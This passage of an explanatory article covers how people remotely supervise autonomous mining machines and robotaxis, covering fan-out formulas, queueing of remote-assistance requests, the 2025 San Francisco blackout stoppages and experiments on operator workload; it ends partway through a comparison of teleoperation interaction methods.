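# Workload, trust and the authority to stop in the remote operation of autonomous machinery

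## How autonomous machines are run from a distance

Autonomous mining machines are haul trucks, drills, dozers, loaders and other heavy vehicles that work with nobody in the cab. Haight and Burgess-Limerick's *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (2023) dates the first commercial fleets of autonomous haul trucks to 2008, at surface mines in Chile and Australia. People still supervise these machines, sometimes from far away. Mining companies at first put their control rooms at the mine, but increasingly they are moving them to remote centres. Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* describes one near Perth Airport, where Rio Tinto's staff coordinate trucks, trains and drills more than 1,500 km away in the Pilbara, the iron-ore region of Western Australia.

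Taking the driver out of the cab ends their exposure to vibration and dust and the risk of being inside a truck when it crashes. People still drive graders, water carts, dozers and light vehicles on the same roads as the trucks, and mechanics and inspectors approach the trucks on foot. The New South Wales Resources Regulator's guideline *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) gives a death as the maximum reasonable consequence of one unintended contact between a person and a moving autonomous machine.

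### Watching, assisting and driving

A remote operator is a person outside the machine, without direct sight of it, who monitors, helps or drives it. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles in Public Road Traffic*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) reviewed the vocabulary used for remote operation of road vehicles. They found that writers use the same term for different tasks and several terms for the same task, though most writers distinguish between monitoring, assistance and driving.

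Remote monitoring means observing and assessing the data a vehicle sends about its position and condition, along with its camera images. The person watching has no influence on how the vehicle moves. In remote assistance, the operator answers a question or approves a manoeuvre, but the machine does the driving. For example, an operator might identify an object that the software could not classify. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation, describes remote assistance as information or advice that a human gives when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote driving, which miners call tele-remote control, means steering, accelerating and braking in real time over a data link.

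Ordering a truck to stop is more than watching it, but it is neither advising the software nor steering, so it fits none of these three categories well. Shi and colleagues report a further category from earlier work, remote intervention, which includes starting a vehicle, releasing it to continue, ordering a safe stop and switching the automation off.

Many machines switch between these modes within minutes. *Mining automation human-systems integration* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works at Northparkes, an underground copper and gold mine in New South Wales. An operator in a control room on the surface drives the loader remotely to fill its bucket, because that part is hard to automate. The loader then travels to the ore bin, dumps its load and returns by itself. Some surface coal mines run dozers in a similar way. The operator drives the first push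 of a strip remotely, and the dozer repeats it for up to 12 passes before the operator must reconnect. Autonomous haul trucks need less driving than either, so the people in charge of them mostly monitor and intervene.

### One haul cycle

The cycle takes place inside an autonomous operating zone, the part of a mine where the company authorises machines to run in autonomous mode. Under ISO 17757, the international safety standard for such machines, a machine in that mode performs all its safety-critical and mining functions without an operator. A person may still tell it where to go.

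Before the trucks can run, a control room planner, whom miners call a builder, lays out lanes, intersections, loading positions and dumping positions in a virtual model of the mine. The trucks follow the model, so it has to match the ground. A truck can reverse into a new heap of dirt if nobody has surveyed the heap into the model. A mismatch can also surprise people. In the collision described in WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the truck was about to enter a turning loop that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings at its intersection.

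The controller supervises the fleet from a control room. Once a truck has an assignment, the control software reserves a section of road that other autonomous trucks keep out of. The truck drives empty to the loading area, loops round and positions itself beside an excavator with a human operator. Once loaded, it drives to a crusher or a waste dump, reverses into place, tips its load and leaves for its next assignment. It uses laser scanners and radar to detect obstacles on the way, and it stops if it loses its network connection.

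Autonomous machines still depend on a good deal of human work. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) studied a Western Australian mine as it changed from manual to driverless haulage. The trucks could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a road divider, so a person had to clear them to proceed past an obstacle. Their sensors also could not recognise a wet road. Drivers had slowed down in the rain and warned one another about slippery stretches, but now staff had to set speed limits on the affected roads through the control system. When a truck failed to complete a tipping assignment, the control room tipped the load remotely. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), a Curtin University study, draws on interviews with 25 employees of a Western Australian mine to examine the residual workload and local workarounds that automation leaves with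 people.

Field crews do the rest of the work, using dozers to clean up spilled rock around the excavator, water carts to wet the roads and graders to repair them. A light-vehicle driver who needs an area free of trucks, to inspect it or to reach a broken machine, locks that area in the control system. Pascoe and colleagues found cases in which autonomous trucks drove into such an area because the driver had forgotten to lock it or had not pressed the button properly.

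Each manned vehicle in the zone normally carries a site awareness system, which transmits the vehicle's position and shows the driver a map of the autonomous trucks. A vehicle without the system needs an escort that has it. On the map, a "permission line" in front of each truck marks where it is about to go, and the truck brakes if a manned vehicle crosses the line. The control software can keep autonomous trucks out of each other's lanes, but it cannot steer or stop a manned vehicle such as a water cart. Preventing a collision with one depends on its driver reading the map correctly and, if that fails, on the truck's brakes, which may have to work on a wet slope.

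### Workload, trust, awareness and the authority to stop

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited attention and time. A controller dealing with a network failure has less attention for a truck that has just begun to slide, and a driver adjusting an on-screen map has less for the intersection ahead. Automation does not reliably lower this demand. In their Northparkes study, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe "clumsy automation", in which designers automate the easy tasks and leave the hard ones to people. Quiet periods become quieter, while busy periods stay as busy or get busier because the operator must also switch the automation on and off. Quiet periods are also risky, because people are poor at watching for rare events.

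Trust is a person's belief that the machine will do what is needed. Reliance is acting as if that belief were true. A controller who doubts a system may still rely on it because there is no time to check. Over-trust, meaning trust that exceeds what the machine can do, makes accidents more likely. A supervisor may fail to notice a fault, especially when faults are rare, and people near the machine may take less care because they expect it to stop. Too little trust is also a problem, because operators who tire of false alarms may ignore or disable a protective device.

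Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Distance weakens perception, since an operator in a control room cannot feel the road, smell hot brakes or hear a failing bearing. The NSW Resources Regulator warns that this loss makes it harder to spot a developing fault quickly. In a mine, no one person has all the information. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, point out that the controller depends on people in the pit to report the state of the roads, while they depend on the controller to tell them what is happening across the fleet. An accident can begin when information known to one person does not reach another who needs it.

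Stop authority is the recognised right and the practical means to halt a machine. One such means is an autonomous stop system, a device that lets a worker halt autonomous machines remotely. Without one, a worker who sees danger has to radio the controller, and the machine keeps moving until the controller answers, understands and acts. In 2018, workers at a Western Australian mine stopped an autonomous drill by radioing its controller after the drill had crossed into an area where people were working. It stopped about 15 metres from a manned drill.

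### The size of the fleet

About 1,070 autonomous haul trucks were at work worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, according to figures that Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite from the consultancy FutureBridge. Forecasters then expected more than 1,800 by the end of 2025, a number the industry passed early. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) puts the total at 5,684 in July 2026, including trucks that are ready for autonomous operation as well as those already running autonomously. Because of that, and because the two totals come from different firms, a fivefold rise in four years is only a rough estimate.

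Almost all the recent growth in the number of autonomous trucks has been in China. S&P Global (2023) reported nearly 1,600 trucks worldwide in May 2023, including 975 in Australia. According to the trade publication Mining Technology, China had 562 in 2024 and 2,090 by July 2025, when Australia had 1,024, Canada 344 and Chile 208. A year later China had 3,843, two-thirds of the world total.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick looked for incident records internationally but obtained detailed descriptions only from Australian authorities. Most of what outsiders know about how autonomous trucks fail therefore concerns Australia, which now has a minority of them.

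### The safety record

The most detailed record from a single site comes from Jimblebar, a BHP iron-ore mine in Western Australia that Pascoe and colleagues studied. Between the 2014 and 2018 financial years, as the mine converted to driverless trucks, its haul-truck incidents fell from about 590 to 51 per million hours of driving. These rates combine manual and driverless trucks.

Over the whole period, manual trucks averaged 968 incidents per million hours and driverless trucks 866, a much smaller difference of about a tenth. Both averages are also higher than the combined rate in any single year, which peaked at about 858, so the figures cannot all be plain counts of incidents divided by hours. The fall at Jimblebar was evidently large, but it is unclear from these figures how much of it automation caused.

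The change in the kind of incident is easier to interpret. The driver was injured in 136 of the 566 incidents with manual trucks, while a technician was injured in three of the 432 with driverless trucks. Breaches of the right-of-way rules between haul trucks disappeared. The driverless trucks instead had lane breaches, in which a truck drifts or slides out of its assigned path (190 incidents), and detections of a possible collision with another machine (135). Staff had filed many of the driverless incidents under financial loss, so the researchers missed them until they widened their search beyond health and safety. A mine that counts only health and safety incidents could make its driverless fleet look better than it is.

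Later company figures show the same pattern. BHP reported in 2022 that autonomous trucks at Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than its non-autonomous mines. Rio Tinto's autonomous sites recorded about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours, against 2.76 at its manual sites. Haight and Burgess-Limerick caution that most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia and may differ from the others in more than their trucks. However, geography alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

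The best public source on how accidents happen is a set of short incident summaries that the Western Australian mines regulator published for the industry. Fifty-three of them, from January 2010 to May 2021, concern autonomous haul trucks. In 18, the largest group, a manned vehicle entered the path that the control system had reserved for a truck. The truck braked each time, but the vehicles still collided in seven cases. In ten summaries, a truck lost traction on a wet road, and two of those slides ended in a collision with another autonomous truck. Others cover broken components, a lightning strike and trucks under manual control.

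About a third of the set concerns encounters between a human driver and a driverless truck. That is good reason to study these encounters closely, but it does not show how often they go wrong. The summaries include neither hours worked nor a comparable group of manual trucks. Without the hours, nobody can turn ten losses of traction into a rate, or tell whether a rise in reports reflects worse trucks or simply more of them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick say they do not know whether autonomous trucks lose traction more often than manual ones, though they think an alert, experienced driver might well notice a wet road in time.

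The set is also a small and selective sample. Jimblebar alone logged 432 driverless incidents in its internal database over a few years, while the regulator has only 53 summaries for the whole state from more than a decade, because mines have to report only some kinds of event. Neither record includes near misses that nobody noticed, and a summary of a few sentences seldom shows what the people involved were thinking. When a light-vehicle driver passes within ten metres of a braking truck and carries on, a reader cannot tell from the summary whether the driver failed to see the truck or was counting on it to stop.

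## How many machines one person can supervise

The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how long each machine can work without help and how long the help takes. In the early 2000s, roboticists at Brigham Young University turned this into a simple formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

### The fan-out formula

The formula uses two times, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define as averages. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend with the robot to restore its performance. The formula is:

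fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a machine can run alone for three minutes and then needs one minute of attention. During those three minutes, the operator can help three other machines for a minute each, then return to the first just as it needs help again. The fan-out is 3 ÷ 1 + 1, or four machines. A fifth would have to wait, and its performance would fall below the threshold.

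Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same number by considering the operator's attention. Each machine in the example takes one minute in every four, a quarter of the operator's time, so four machines take all of it. Driving a car takes nearly all of a person's attention, so nobody can drive two at once. The same limit applies to remote driving, but one person can remotely assist far more machines.

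A company chooses its own threshold, so it can give each person more machines, without improving the machines, by accepting slower or less reliable work. The formula applies only to identical machines doing independent jobs. For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues use a stricter test, in which every machine's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. If three machines each need a minute of attention, a fourth that can run alone for only two minutes makes the group unmanageable, however long the other three can run.

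Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), measured how the number of robots one person can operate depends on the robots and their surroundings. Eight people at a time, each with 18 robots available, competed for cash prizes by finding targets in simulated mazes. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. It was about 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.1 for robots that could plan a path around obstacles. With fewer obstacles, the figure for the planning robots rose to 9.1. In another test, tripling the speed of the simplest robots reduced fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, which meant the operator could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

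A supervision ratio that works on a quiet, dry haul road may fail on the same road in traffic or at a higher speed limit. The simulated robots in Olsen and Wood's study never crashed. Olsen and Wood expected operators to trust real robots less, and so to leave them alone for shorter periods.

### Waiting, switching and unnoticed problems

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without an operator, by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress. Their results were consistently too high because, as videotapes showed, operators redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with longer ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) divides neglect time into how long a robot can run alone and how long its operator believes it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out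 models both overestimated the fan-out people achieved. Actual fan-out fell further below its upper limit as the gap between the operator's belief and the robot's ability widened.

Switching between machines also takes time. An operator who turns to a new machine has to work out where it is, what it was doing and what went wrong, and the machine's performance may keep falling in the meantime. Olsen and Wood count this as part of interaction time, together with choosing which robot to help, solving its problem and entering the command. Choosing and switching should both take longer as the number of robots grows. Interaction time measured with one robot will then be too short for a fleet, and the formula will overestimate how many robots one person can supervise.

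The formula also leaves no room for waiting. It works only if the machines need help one after another, like patients with well-spaced appointments. If two need help at once, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add this wait to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

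In the example above, an extra half-minute of switching cuts the fan-out from four to three. Another half-minute of waiting cuts it to 2.5, so the operator can reliably manage only two machines.

In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, 12 people, most of them with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated military drones. The drones flew themselves, but the operators had to change plans when something unexpected happened, seven times in an easy half-hour session and 13 times in a hard one. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when their operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting time in the easy session and 72% in the hard one.

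Adding these waits to the formula lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The largest came with software that predicted busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages could easily change in a larger study. The gap between 35 and 264 seconds is less likely to be due to chance and suggests that noticing a problem can take far longer than reaching the front of the queue.

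Robotaxi companies avoid much of this delay by having the vehicle request help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that its remote assistance staff do not continuously watch any vehicle. They answer questions from the driving software, which can accept or reject their advice. This lets staff serve many more vehicles, because they spend no time watching the ones that are running well. But if the software makes a mistake without detecting a problem, it sends no request, and nobody may be watching the vehicle.

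### A remote centre as a queue

When vehicles send requests to a shared pool of staff, the remote centre works like a telephone call centre, so the mathematics of queues applies. Suppose a company runs 100 vehicles with five agents on duty. Each vehicle stops and requests help twice per hour of movement, and each answer takes one minute. If an agent is always free, a vehicle moves for an average of 30 minutes and then waits for one minute. On average, 30/31 of the fleet, or about 97 vehicles, is moving.

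In practice some requests arrive close together. If requests come at random and answers vary in length around an average of one minute, all five agents are busy at once a little over a quarter of the time. The average wait is about eight seconds, and about 96 vehicles keep moving. Each agent is busy 64% of the time, which is close to a sensible limit, since Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time.

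Now suppose each vehicle needs help ten times per hour of movement. Five agents can answer at most 300 requests an hour, so they can keep only 30 vehicles moving. The other 70 stand still, five with an agent and 65 in the queue. A new request waits 13 minutes, the time the agents take to clear those 65.

| Requests per vehicle, per hour of movement | Vehicles moving | Vehicles standing | Average wait for an agent |
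|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 96 | about 4 | 8 seconds |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 30 | 70 | 13 minutes |
| 20 | 15 | 85 | 16 minutes |

The change from seconds to minutes comes at a low request rate. At a little over three requests per vehicle per hour, the five agents have no spare time left, so about one extra request per vehicle per hour would saturate a centre that looks comfortably staffed on an ordinary day. Handling ten requests per vehicle per hour would take 15 agents, who would have almost no spare time.

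The collapse is also fast. Starting from normal running, half the fleet is at a standstill within about seven minutes of the jump to ten requests. If the rate then drops back to two, the five agents need about 23 minutes to get 95 vehicles moving again. A company that calls in extra staff when the queue becomes visible will usually be too late to prevent the collapse.

Fan-out gives the same capacity. At ten requests an hour, the neglect time is six minutes, so each agent can handle seven vehicles and five agents can handle 35. These are the 30 moving vehicles and the five receiving help. The formula does not show the other 65 vehicles waiting in the queue.

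*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), one of several published staffing models of this kind, describes a system in which one vehicle can create many tasks at once. As the vehicle approaches a confusing scene, software simulates several ways the scene might develop and sends each to a different remote worker, so that an answer is ready whichever one occurs. Larger batches cover more possibilities but produce sharper peaks in workload. Twenty tasks of one minute each that arrive together will occupy five workers for four minutes, even if all five were idle beforehand.

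Daw and colleagues set staffing by the probability that demand exceeds capacity, because an average hides peaks in demand. They warn that the usual bell-curve approximation may be unreliable for this purpose when requests are infrequent, since staffing depends on the rare extremes. They still found that remote centres would need far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car would.

Remote driving gives smaller savings because each person can drive only one vehicle at a time. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulates remotely driven trucks whose drivers can switch to another truck between trips. A company can set its ratio of drivers to trucks by the longest queue or the average delay it will accept. With six drivers for every ten trucks, it saves 40% of its driver labour. In one scenario, the day's work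 took 598 minutes with remote driving and 560 without it. The University of Minnesota's *Could Remote Drivers Be the Future of Ride Hailing?* similarly describes how a taxi service with more vehicles than remote drivers can match or improve on the usual service.

All of these savings depend on vehicles needing human help at different times. A large centre copes with random bursts of requests better than a small one, because a burst from one district usually coincides with a lull in another. A large centre loses this advantage when one event affects the whole fleet.

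Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, estimated how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle were automated. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) applies the estimate to an emergency in which vehicles need help simultaneously, with 147,000 requests for 19,072 remote drivers, or nearly eight vehicles per driver.

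### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, so in principle they could cross without help. But according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a car would occasionally ask a person to confirm that its choice was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

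Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood waiting in already congested streets. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. The number of cars may be lower, because the data Waymo gave the state regulator list 1,593 stoppages, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and one car can stop more than once. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and the city's first responders moved at least two of those cars.

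The backlog also hindered emergency services. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. The surge slowed Waymo's telephone line for first responders too. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold. The full effect may have been larger, since San Francisco told the state regulator that the city's own records could not give a complete picture.

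The queueing example helps explain how a small precaution could overload remote agents. Few cars meet a dark signal on an ordinary day, so an occasional check takes almost none of the agents' time, but in a blackout every car in the affected area meets one dark signal after another. Waymo has not published the number of requests or agents on duty, so outsiders cannot calculate how far demand exceeded capacity.

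The order in which agents answered requests may also have mattered. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written shortly after the blackout, Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause worse delays than a shortage of staff alone. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. In such a jam, helping the car at the back achieves nothing until someone frees the car in front. Smith presents this as speculation, but it points to a weakness in the simple model, which assumes that a standing vehicle adds nothing to the workload even though a car stopped on a street can block another and cause a new request.

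Smith also considers what a car does while it waits. A long queue wastes time and money if the car keeps moving safely or pulls over, but a car that waits in a traffic lane can block an ambulance.

Waymo has since begun sending its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively, with fewer checks. This is its most effective change, because it reduces the number of requests for help. At a hearing before city legislators on 2 March 2026, the company said that it had also created a triage system for urgent problems and given its hotline dispatchers more training. Triage can help staff free a car that is blocking a fire engine first, but it does not increase the number of requests they can answer per hour. The company would not say when it would expand its capacity to respond.

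### Staffing ratios on public roads

In its figures for 17 February 2026, Waymo reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The 70 include a specialist team that handles collisions and deals with the police, so fewer are free for routine questions. About half of Waymo's agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

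Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week. That is less than two minutes of help per ride on average, even if they never pause, so the cars clearly drive themselves most of the time.

Spare capacity on a bad day is much harder to judge. If an answer takes one minute, 70 agents can give 4,200 answers an hour, or 1.4 for each vehicle in the fleet. That is plenty if each car asks once every few hours, but far too few if many cars ask at every other junction. Companies do not publish how often cars ask for help, which would settle the matter. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say.

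The companies have been more willing to publish network delay. Waymo puts the median one-way delay between car and agent at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. These figures leave out the time a request waits for a free person, which was the delay that mattered during the blackout.

A second mass stoppage, in China, had a different cause. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, according to a police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops. There were minor collisions but no injuries.

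Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (2026) describes a passenger who spent more than 90 minutes on an overpass among trucks and at first could not reach customer service. The trouble began with the city's power supply in San Francisco and apparently with the company's own system in Wuhan. In both cities, many cars needed people's help at the same moment, which an average staffing ratio does not cover.

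*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* found no jurisdiction in 2024 that required one remote operator for each vehicle, though some American states require a remote operator to be available while companies test cars without a driver on board. Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in 2026, and he asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, to investigate.

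Waymo's ratio of one to 43 may already be out of date. By August 2026 the company had cars in 15 American cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars there kept meeting situations they had no script for. If new cities bring more requests per car, a ratio that was adequate in February would leave less spare capacity for the next surge, even if Waymo has hired agents as fast as it has added cars.

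## What experiments show about remote operators' workload

The staffing calculation assumes that a free operator is also ready and will answer each request in the usual time. Experiments suggest that this time varies with what else the operator is doing, how hard the request is and how long the operator has been idle. Most of these experiments concern road vehicles, and several come from the German Aerospace Center (DLR).

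### How researchers measure workload

Many studies use a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate it on six scales, usually from 1 to 21:

- mental demand: how much thinking it took
- physical demand: how much bodily exertion it took
- temporal demand: how rushed they felt
- performance: how well they think they did
- effort: how hard they had to work to do that well
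- frustration: how irritated or discouraged they felt

Researchers often average the six ratings into one score. The score depends on memory and on what each person regards as a high number. It can also hide half a minute of high workload in an otherwise easy session. Desk work needs little physical exertion, which lowers the average even when the work is mentally exhausting. There is no agreed score at which work becomes unsafe.

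Performance measures, such as response times and errors, relate more directly to safety. However, people can keep up their performance for a while by trying harder, so a rising workload may not show in these measures until they have no effort to spare. Quick responses are also hard to interpret, because they can come from skill or haste.

Sensors can monitor an operator during the work. Under mental load, pupils tend to widen and people tend to look at fewer things for longer. Drooping eyelids and frequent blinking suggest fatigue. But pupils also respond to light, and an eye tracker can't show whether someone understood what they looked at. Stress makes people sweat, which makes their skin conduct electricity better, but a warm room has the same effect. The heart tends to beat faster and more regularly under stress, but moving about also changes the heartbeat.

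### Adding a memory test to the job

Walocha, Schrank and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance*, tested these measures on 37 people at a simulated DLR control desk with seven screens. The participants were 22 to 31 years old and had the engineering or technical qualifications that German law requires for the job. They handled three kinds of request: clearing a vehicle to continue after it had stopped at a puddle, setting waypoints around a parked car that blocked the lane, and choosing a new route when the road was closed.

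The researchers added a memory test to raise the workload. A recorded voice read out a digit every five seconds, and the participant said whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that.

| Measure | No memory test | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX score (1 to 21) | 6.6 | 8.9 | 10.5 |
| Time to start on a request | 7.0 s | 6.1 s | 6.0 s |
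| Time to complete it | 43.9 s | 40.8 s | 47.5 s |
| Pupil diameter | 3.09 mm | 3.12 mm | 3.20 mm |

People reported more workload with a memory test than without one, and the most with the harder of its two versions. But they started on requests sooner with a test than without one, and finished fastest with the easier version. Practice probably explains much of this improvement in speed, because everyone handled the requests without the test first. Comparing the two versions is fairer because they came in random order. The harder version made people take about 17% longer to complete a request than the easier one.

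Of the eight bodily measures, only pupil size and the baseline level of skin conductance changed reliably with workload. Heart rate rose from about 68 to 70 beats a minute, too little to rule out chance after correcting for the number of measures tested. Even the reliable changes were small compared with the differences between people. Average pupil size grew by about a tenth of a millimetre, while the usual spread among participants was three or four times that. A control room would therefore have to compare each operator with their own normal readings.

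The researchers then trained software to recognise the three levels of workload and tested it on people whose data had not been used in training. It was right 58% of the time, against 33% for guessing. When it reported a high workload, it was wrong in 43% of cases. When it only had to detect whether there was a memory test, it was right 77% of the time. That is a modest gain over the 67% it would have scored by reporting a test every time, since two-thirds of the cases included one.

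The software relied mostly on skin conductance, which was reliably higher with the test than without it but did not differ reliably between the test's two versions. Since the work without the test came earlier, some of the rise may reflect time spent in the laboratory rather than workload.

### Frequent requests and complex requests

Remote operators' workload comes from how often vehicles request help and how hard the requests are. An hour with 50 simple confirmations loads an operator differently from an hour with one confusing set of roadworks. A memory test is a convenient way to add mental load in an experiment, but it does not reproduce these demands.

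Walocha, Valerio and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, varied the frequency and complexity of requests separately in a simulator. When requests were both frequent and complex, people took longer to complete them and made more errors. When requests were rare, people were slower to start on one after a break. People performed worst on several measures when requests were rare and complex.

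The two kinds of workload also produced different bodily signs. Heart rate and its variability changed with the frequency of requests, while brief peaks in skin conductance changed with their complexity, so a single sensor could miss one kind of workload. The heart measures may have revealed so little in the memory-test experiment because it did not vary how often requests arrived.

Eye movements only partly distinguish the conditions. Valerio, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment and Prediction of Remote Operators' Mental Workload Through AoI Data*, tracked how long, how often and in what order operators looked at each part of a fleet display. On a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases, their software scored above 80% at telling slow periods from fast ones and up to 72% at telling easy requests from hard ones, but only 48% at identifying all four combinations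 of speed and difficulty. The most dangerous combination in the simulator was hard requests at a slow pace, which software that can only tell slow periods from fast ones would not pick out.

### Why quiet periods slow people down

The poor results with rare requests are an example of underload, a workload so low that performance suffers. With nothing to do, the operator's attention drifts, and they stop keeping track of where the vehicles are and what is happening around them. Researchers call this being "out of the loop". The operator may then be slow to start on a simple request but still handle it well. A complex request requires more knowledge of the situation, so the operator may also take longer to solve it or get it wrong.

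Too much work and too little can both make an operator miss something. *Multimodal Assessment of Mental Workload During Automated Vehicle Remote Assistance* cites a survey of professional air traffic controllers that linked low workload to mind-wandering. The survey linked high workload to failing to see or hear things and to persisting with a plan that no longer worked.

A company could keep its operators alert by giving each of them more vehicles, but it would lose spare capacity for a surge in requests. Extra tasks during quiet periods might also keep operators alert, but could slow them down, as the harder memory test did. Those tasks would have to stop as soon as a request arrived, and would help most if they kept the operator's attention on the vehicles.

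### Supervising ten trucks

Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, came closer to the work of a mine controller by having each participant supervise a fleet of ten simulated trucks travelling between two freight terminals. The fifteen participants were employees of the truck maker Scania, most of whom developed automated vehicles. After about 15 minutes' introduction, they had to keep the trucks evenly spaced and respond to alerts while describing their thoughts aloud. The session lasted about an hour and a half.

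The operators watched and assisted the trucks from a desk with a mouse and keyboard. For remote driving, they rolled their chair to a second desk with a steering wheel and pedals. Five kinds of event could occur:

- Roadworks delayed the trucks. The delay appeared in the list of vehicles, and the operator did not have to act.
- A truck's sensors could not confirm that a puddle was safe, so the operator drove the truck through it.
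- A bathtub blocked part of the road, and the operator gave the truck permission to cross the side line.
- A truck stopped short of its loading bay, and the operator drove it in.
- A sensor failed. The truck slowed to 30 km/h, and the operator ordered it to make a safe stop.

Each alert made a sound and appeared in three places on the screen. One was a banner that disappeared after a few seconds to avoid distracting the operator. The other two notices stayed until the operator dealt with them. Several operators still missed alerts. The researchers concluded that alerts should be more conspicuous and require confirmation. Operators also wanted the system to rank alerts so they would know when to drop one task for another. The ranking would have to depend on the traffic as well as the fault, because a truck that breaks down at a terminal entrance soon holds up the trucks behind it.

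Several participants thought one person could easily watch ten trucks if nothing else was happening, but worried about several trucks having problems at once. Some were bored even though the session was short and they had to keep talking. Andersson and colleagues expect remote operators to be out of the loop for part of their working time. They recommend designing the job and its displays to help operators get back into the loop, instead of relying on constant vigilance.

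The trust problem arose during remote driving. The driving desk gave a narrow view of the road, and the extra camera images were on the other desk, where drivers hardly used them. One participant felt they could proceed only by trusting the system, though they would have preferred more information. The poor view forced this reliance, so it is weak evidence about trust. Participants also asked who would be responsible if they hit something they had not been able to see.

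Participants treated switching between watching, assisting and driving as a natural part of the job, although the researchers had expected it to take effort, or at least time. Their workload came from the problems they had to solve. This is encouraging for mines where one person both watches machines and drives them remotely. However, the evidence is self-reported, and a switch that feels easy can still take several seconds. The system also told participants when to take over, so they did not have the harder job of noticing when they were needed.

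### Changing what the operator does and sees

One way to reduce workload is to ask less of the operator. At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Nick, Käppler and Deml compared three ways of guiding a stopped vehicle (*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*). Eighteen people aged 19 to 35 watched six recorded traffic scenes and responded to each scene with all three methods, using a touch pen. In one method, they told the vehicle whether an obstacle was static, moving or not really there. In another, they drew a path, and in the third they tapped a series of waypoints on the road.

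| Method | NASA-TLX score (1 to 21) | Average time per request |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the obstacle | 5.0 | 28 s |
| Drawing a path | 6.9 | 34 s |
| Setting waypoints | 6.2 | 36 s |

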